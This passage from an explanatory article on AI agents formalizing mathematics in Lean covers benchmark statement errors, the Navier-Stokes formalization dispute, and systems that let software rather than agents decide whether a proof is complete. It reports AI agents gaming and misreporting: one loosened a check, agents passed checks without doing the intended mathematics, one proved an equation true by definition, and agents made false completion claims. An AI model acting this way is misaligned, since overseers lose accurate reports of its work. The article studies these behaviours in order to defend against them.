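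To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected 20 problems with confirmed faults. Two provers had solved none of them, because the statements were impossible to prove. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. In ProofNet, however, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and its overall score may hide them because their effects partly cancel out.

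FormalConjectures is Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements, many of them open problems. By October 2, 2026, it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements that did not match the intended mathematics, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). These counts don't give an error rate, because a single statement may have needed several corrections and others may still be wrong. Errors in open problems are also hard to notice, because nobody has a proof to compare with the formal version.

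Careful experts make such mistakes too. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements of the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. After people had reviewed every statement, the team had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mismatches. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, and the team corrected them before publication.

For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem left out an assumption and was false as written. Most of these omissions were trivial. One theorem, for example, gives an upper limit on a quantity that is always positive. The limit is proportional to the logarithm of a number ℓ, so it is 0 when ℓ = 1 and the theorem fails. The authors had meant ℓ to be at least 2. Copying such a theorem exactly would produce a false formal statement, so the team had to work out what the authors meant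 and sometimes asked them.

The prompt for these AI reviews suggested testing special cases and looking for an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof. These checks can expose errors that are hard to see by reading, but a person still has to judge the results. In tests by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, an older model, GPT-5.2, detected 91% of known faults in benchmark statements, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real.

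Comparator cannot replace this review, because if the trusted file contains the wrong statement, comparator will enforce it.

#### The Navier–Stokes proof

A formal proof can also differ from the prose proof it accompanies, even if both are about the same theorem. People dispute whether this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite, and published a Lean version alongside the prose.

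Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. They distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, the formal statement is already correct, and the model only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts without `sorry` or extra axioms. The second is to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and the steps of its arguments. A model can succeed at the first task by finding a different proof, which would leave any error in the prose undetected.

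Suppose a paper argues that the running example, 0 + n = n, holds for every natural number because it holds for 0, 1 and 2. The theorem is true, but the argument is invalid, since three cases don't establish the rest. A model asked to formalize the paper could instead write the earlier proof by induction, and Lean would accept it. That would confirm the theorem, but the paper's argument would still be invalid.

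Bastounis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that faithful translation is extremely hard. They use the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many successive limits an algorithm needs to reach an answer. Deciding whether a computer program will ever stop has an index of 1, because an algorithm can run the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" from then on. Its answer will eventually be right, although nobody may be able to tell when. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose has an infinite index, so no finite number of limits is enough in general.

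This result covers every possible text, including the most difficult. It does not show how often models mistranslate ordinary papers, or that any particular translation is wrong. The examples of actual mismatches, including the Navier–Stokes proof, are more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a formalization.

Even if Bastounis and colleagues are right about the mismatch, it does not follow that the formal theorem is unproved. A complete Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem establishes that theorem, whether or not the paper gives a valid argument for it. Three claims that sound alike therefore need different evidence:

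| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The formal theorem is proved | A successful build, a clean axiom audit and, ideally, a second kernel |
| The formal theorem is the one the paper states | A comparison of the formal statement and its definitions with the paper |
| The proof in the paper is correct | A review of the written argument, or a formal proof that follows it step by step |

A model that writes "Lean has verified the proof in the paper" makes the claim in the last row. If it has only compiled a Lean proof of the same theorem, it has no evidence for that claim, even if every line of its code is correct.

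## Systems that take the verdict from the checker

A false success claim is most harmful when a person or a script accepts it without checking. In several systems from 2026, an agent cannot mark its own proof as finished. It can ask the system to close the task, but ordinary software runs the proof checker and decides whether to close it.

### From request to verdict

Suppose that a user wants a proof of the earlier example, that 0 + (0 + n) = n for every natural number n, and an agent reports that it has finished. The systems differ in detail, but a thorough one would go through these steps, starting before the agent begins work:

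1. Fix the formal statement. The software stores the theorem and the definitions it uses where the agent cannot edit them.
2. Rebuild the proof. The software copies the agent's file to a separate environment with known versions of Lean and Mathlib and compiles it there. Any changes the agent made to its own build settings have no effect.
3. Count the placeholders. This locates any gaps in the file itself.
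4. Run the axiom audit. This catches added axioms and gaps in other files, such as a placeholder in the lemma `zero_plus`.
5. Compare the theorem with the stored statement. This catches the earlier version that takes 0 + m = m as a hypothesis.
6. Report success only if every check has passed.

The software also needs a rule for checks that do not run. DeepSeek's harness seems to have treated the absence of an error message as success. Fyan, a system for formalizing whole documents (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *FYAN*), requires that the placeholder count be available and zero, and it treats missing or outdated evidence as a failure.

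### How four systems divide the work

In Trellis, Pegden's system for formalizing research papers, one agent writes the proofs, another directs the work, and others review it. A program called the supervisor runs every build that counts. The writing agent can test its code on the same checker, so it doesn't waste a round on code that works only in its own setup. But it cannot change how the checker reaches its verdict.

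Before proof work starts, a person approves the formal statements of the paper's main theorems and every definition that affects their meaning. The supervisor identifies these definitions. If a later edit changes one of them, even by replacing a 3 with a 4, the supervisor requests approval again. Rewriting a proof does not require new approval, because it cannot change the theorem's statement.

This greatly reduces how much a person has to read. Pegden used Trellis on a 2026 paper by Domagoj Bradač about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns are unavoidable. The resulting Lean code has 12,854 lines and 156 theorems, definitions and other components. Only nine of these, the five main theorems and four definitions, determine what the main results mean.

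Trellis relies on its agents only to make progress. If the writing agent can't prove a step, it can split the step into smaller ones, but other agents have to agree that each new statement adds something. This requirement is Pegden's remedy for empty wrapping, in which agents keep repackaging an unproved assumption. A bad decision by the reviewing agents could waste days of work, but it could not get an unfinished proof accepted.

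Prove2Me, the platform behind the Fermat project, is open to anyone with an AI agent. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform keeps each theorem separate from its proofs. Nobody can edit a theorem once it is on the platform. Contributors submit each proof as a file containing a theorem named `solution`, which must match the original statement exactly and use no `sorry` or new axioms.

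People check only each project's main goal, its definitions and the milestone lemmas that structure the proof. The person proposing the project has to confirm each of these statements individually, and a moderator then reviews the project. Agents can add other lemmas without human review. A badly stated lemma may be useless, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof of the main goal.

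A separate agent translates each core statement from Lean back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source, so that a person who does not read Lean can compare the translation with the original. In an example about factorials, the agent flagged that the Lean statement did not require n to be at least 3 and so included n = 0. An error in the translation could still hide an error in the Lean.

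Fyan gives more of this job to a model, which breaks the source text and the Lean statement into parts and records how each pair of parts compares. Code then gives the whole statement the lowest grade that any part received, so good matches can't offset a bad one. Fyan freezes each statement it accepts, and any later change cancels the acceptance. The proving agent reports that it has finished by sending the message COMPLETE, which Zhao and colleagues describe as "only a request".

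The comparison of statements is the weakest part of this process, and if Fyan freezes a wrong statement, every later check will enforce it. Zhao and colleagues tested the comparison on 300 pairs of informal and formal statements, of which 206 did not match by their own strict criterion. Fyan missed 46 of these mismatches, while the same model missed 75 when asked directly for a verdict. By the benchmark's original, more lenient labels, Fyan missed 19 mismatches and the directly asked model missed 27, but Fyan also rejected 39 acceptable statements, compared with 8 for the model.

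ProsaBuddy, the Rocq system, avoids this translation problem because the user supplies the lemma in Rocq. A lead agent splits the lemma into smaller goals for other agents. An agent that fails reports why and what information it lacked, and the lead agent can then split that goal further while keeping the proofs that worked. The lead agent also checks that the pieces fit together, and the proof then has to pass a separate audit. Liu and colleagues designed the system to return either a verified proof or a declaration of failure, so an agent that cannot finish does not have to claim that it did.

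### A theorem behind MIP\* = RE

The formalization by Lu and colleagues provides a long record of how such checks work in practice. MIP\* = RE is a result about what a referee can verify by questioning two powerful provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. Lu and colleagues formalized a theorem about a test in which the provers answer questions about a polynomial. Under the theorem, if the provers pass with high probability, their answers must be close to those of provers who actually evaluate a shared polynomial.

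Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean, and the proof took 63 days. At first, the project treated a task as finished when its target theorem compiled. The team added five further checks, mostly in response to problems it had already seen:

| Check | What it looks for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom audit | Placeholders or added axioms behind a theorem | The team added it after merging, then removing, a theorem that depended on `sorry` |
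| Hypothesis scan | A hypothesis that repeats the conclusion | It matched one past version of the project, but reviewers had already found that problem |
| Name scan | Words such as "Bridge" or "Assumptions" in theorems taken from the paper | It flagged 63 items in the version of May 6, and none in versions after May 11 |
| Review of helper structures | Bundles of assumptions that nothing constructs or uses | The team removed several unused bundles |
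| Check of completion marks | Results marked complete whose code contains warning terms | Its first audit found no hidden gaps |

The figures for the two scans come from running the final version of each on 23 past versions of the project. The name scan is useful but crude, since an agent could avoid it by choosing different names. A clean result also doesn't mean the mathematics is finished. One lemma behind the flagged theorems remained unproved until May 19, eight days after the last flagged name disappeared.

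Reviewers found most of the problems before the automatic checks could. Between mid-May and mid-July, these checks ran 4,113 times on proposed changes. Of the 49 runs that failed, 42 did so for technical reasons such as timeouts, and the other seven found real problems. Over the whole project, reviewers, mostly bots, wrote 21,651 comments and reports, 55% of which concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper.

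Some errors need this kind of review because the code looks normal. In one case, an agent had to prove that two formulas describe the same operator. It defined the first formula as the second, so the equation was true by definition and Lean accepted it. Reviewers took 29 days to notice. In another case, a lemma required projections close to a given measurement, but the formal version omitted the closeness requirement. An agent satisfied it with a projection on an unrelated one-dimensional space. An automated reviewer noted the risk before the change merged, but its warning could not block the merge.

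The project recorded one case of an agent loosening a check. An audit caught it, and the team reversed the change before merging. Automated reviewers read their instructions from the protected main version of the project, so an agent cannot relax the review of its own change.

Fixing the statement in advance causes trouble if the published theorem is false. In this theorem, k is a sampling parameter that must be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d limits the polynomial's degree. If d = 0, the printed condition allows k = 0, which makes the error bound 0 because it is a multiple of k². The theorem then implies that a constant polynomial matches the provers' answers exactly, which is impossible if they answer 0 at one point and 1 at another.

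A system that only enforced the printed statement would reject every honest attempt to prove it. In this project, agents wrote a note about each suspected disagreement with the paper, and people decided whether to correct the paper's mathematics or the Lean code. The 25 notes led to two changes in the theorem's conditions, one of which was to require that k be greater than 0. One of the original paper's authors then checked the final statement, and the team used comparator to check the proof against a separate copy of that statement.

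### What the checks cost

The project used about 30 billion tokens, the units of text that models read and write, according to its records. That is roughly 238,000 per line of finished Lean. The metered charges came to $10,182, excluding subscriptions and other access with no price in the logs. These figures cover writing the proofs as well as checking them. Pegden's formalization of the Ramsey paper was much smaller. It took about two days and used 35% of the weekly allowance of a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

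Rebuilding everything after each edit would add a lot of computing time. Trellis instead checks each edited proof assuming that the statements it imports are true. The whole result is proved only when all those statements have passed their own checks.

Human review is harder to speed up. For *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, which turned a textbook into Lean, experts spent about six person-months reviewing and repairing the agents' work. They substantially rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

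Stricter automatic checks can increase this workload. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) combined reviews by language models with two mechanical checks while formalizing a reference work on mathematical functions. One tests formulas at sample values. The other replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the hypotheses probably contradict each other, as in the earlier theorem that every natural number less than 0 equals 7.

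On a test set of 182 correct and 289 incorrect statements, the combined method accepted 5 incorrect ones, compared with 28 for GPT-5.5 alone. But it also flagged 82 of the correct statements, while GPT-5.5 alone flagged 32. Mei and Douglas chose this balance because a false alarm creates some extra work, while a wrong statement may go unnoticed in a library that other proofs rely on.

### Reporting unfinished work truthfully

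A yes-or-no check gives the same result for an empty file and for a long proof with one small gap. The second file may contain weeks of useful work. The labels in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, PROVED, PARTIAL and FALSE, let an agent report such work without claiming too much. Software could check each label too:

| Label | Example of a truthful report | How software could check it |
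|---|---|---|
| PROVED | 0 + (0 + n) = n for every n | A clean build and axiom audit, with the statement unchanged |
| PARTIAL | The theorem follows from `zero_plus`, which is still unproved | The file builds, and `zero_plus` contains the only placeholder |
| FALSE | 0 + (0 + n) = n + 1 fails when n = 0 | Lean accepts a proof that the statement is false |

Prove2Me already accepts the strongest form of the last label, a proof of the statement's negation. An agent can submit this disproof, and the platform checks it like any other proof. This would have given Claude Opus 4 an honest way to finish the training task with the false inequality, since it had already found a counterexample.

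The PARTIAL label is harder to interpret. One missing lemma may contain almost all the difficulty, so a list of the open statements is more informative than a count or a percentage. The agent may also not know why it is stuck. In the logic textbook, one rule allows a conclusion about every object only if the argument started from an arbitrary one. An agent left out this condition, which appears at the end of a long definition, and when a later proof kept failing, it could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. PARTIAL would have been a truthful label, but the definition needed correcting before anyone continued.

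Mei and Douglas require each theorem either to pass the proof stage or to appear in a file named `UNPROVEN.md` with the reason it failed. Another agent reviews these explanations, makes simple fixes and leaves the difficult cases to people. This review matters because, as Mei and Douglas warn, an agent working alone may skip a task and misreport its status.

A summary can be confusing even when the labels are accurate. The introduction to the logic paper reports that the project proved 86% of the theorems and lemmas. A later section counts 81 of 145, or 56%, with complete machine-checked proofs. The two figures may count different things, such as individual Lean declarations and whole textbook items. Software could prevent this confusion by calculating the total from the checked labels and naming the unit it counts.

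### What the model can still claim

These designs prevent the system from accepting a false claim, but the model can still make one. An agent can write "the proof is complete" in a chat or a code comment even though the software has rejected the file. In Fyan, a model also writes a review of each finished part of a project for people to read. If the review disagrees with the software's counts, the counts take precedence, but someone who reads only the review may not notice the disagreement.

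Required checks may reduce false claims as well as block them, as they did in the study of mechanical parts. But they can also encourage agents to produce whatever will pass. Lu and colleagues found that agents kept discovering ways to pass individual checks without doing the intended mathematics, so the team had to keep revising the checks.

A log of rejected COMPLETE messages from a system like Fyan could help researchers count false success claims. They would still need to read the text the agent sent with each one, because an agent that writes "please check whether this passes" has not claimed that the proof is finished.
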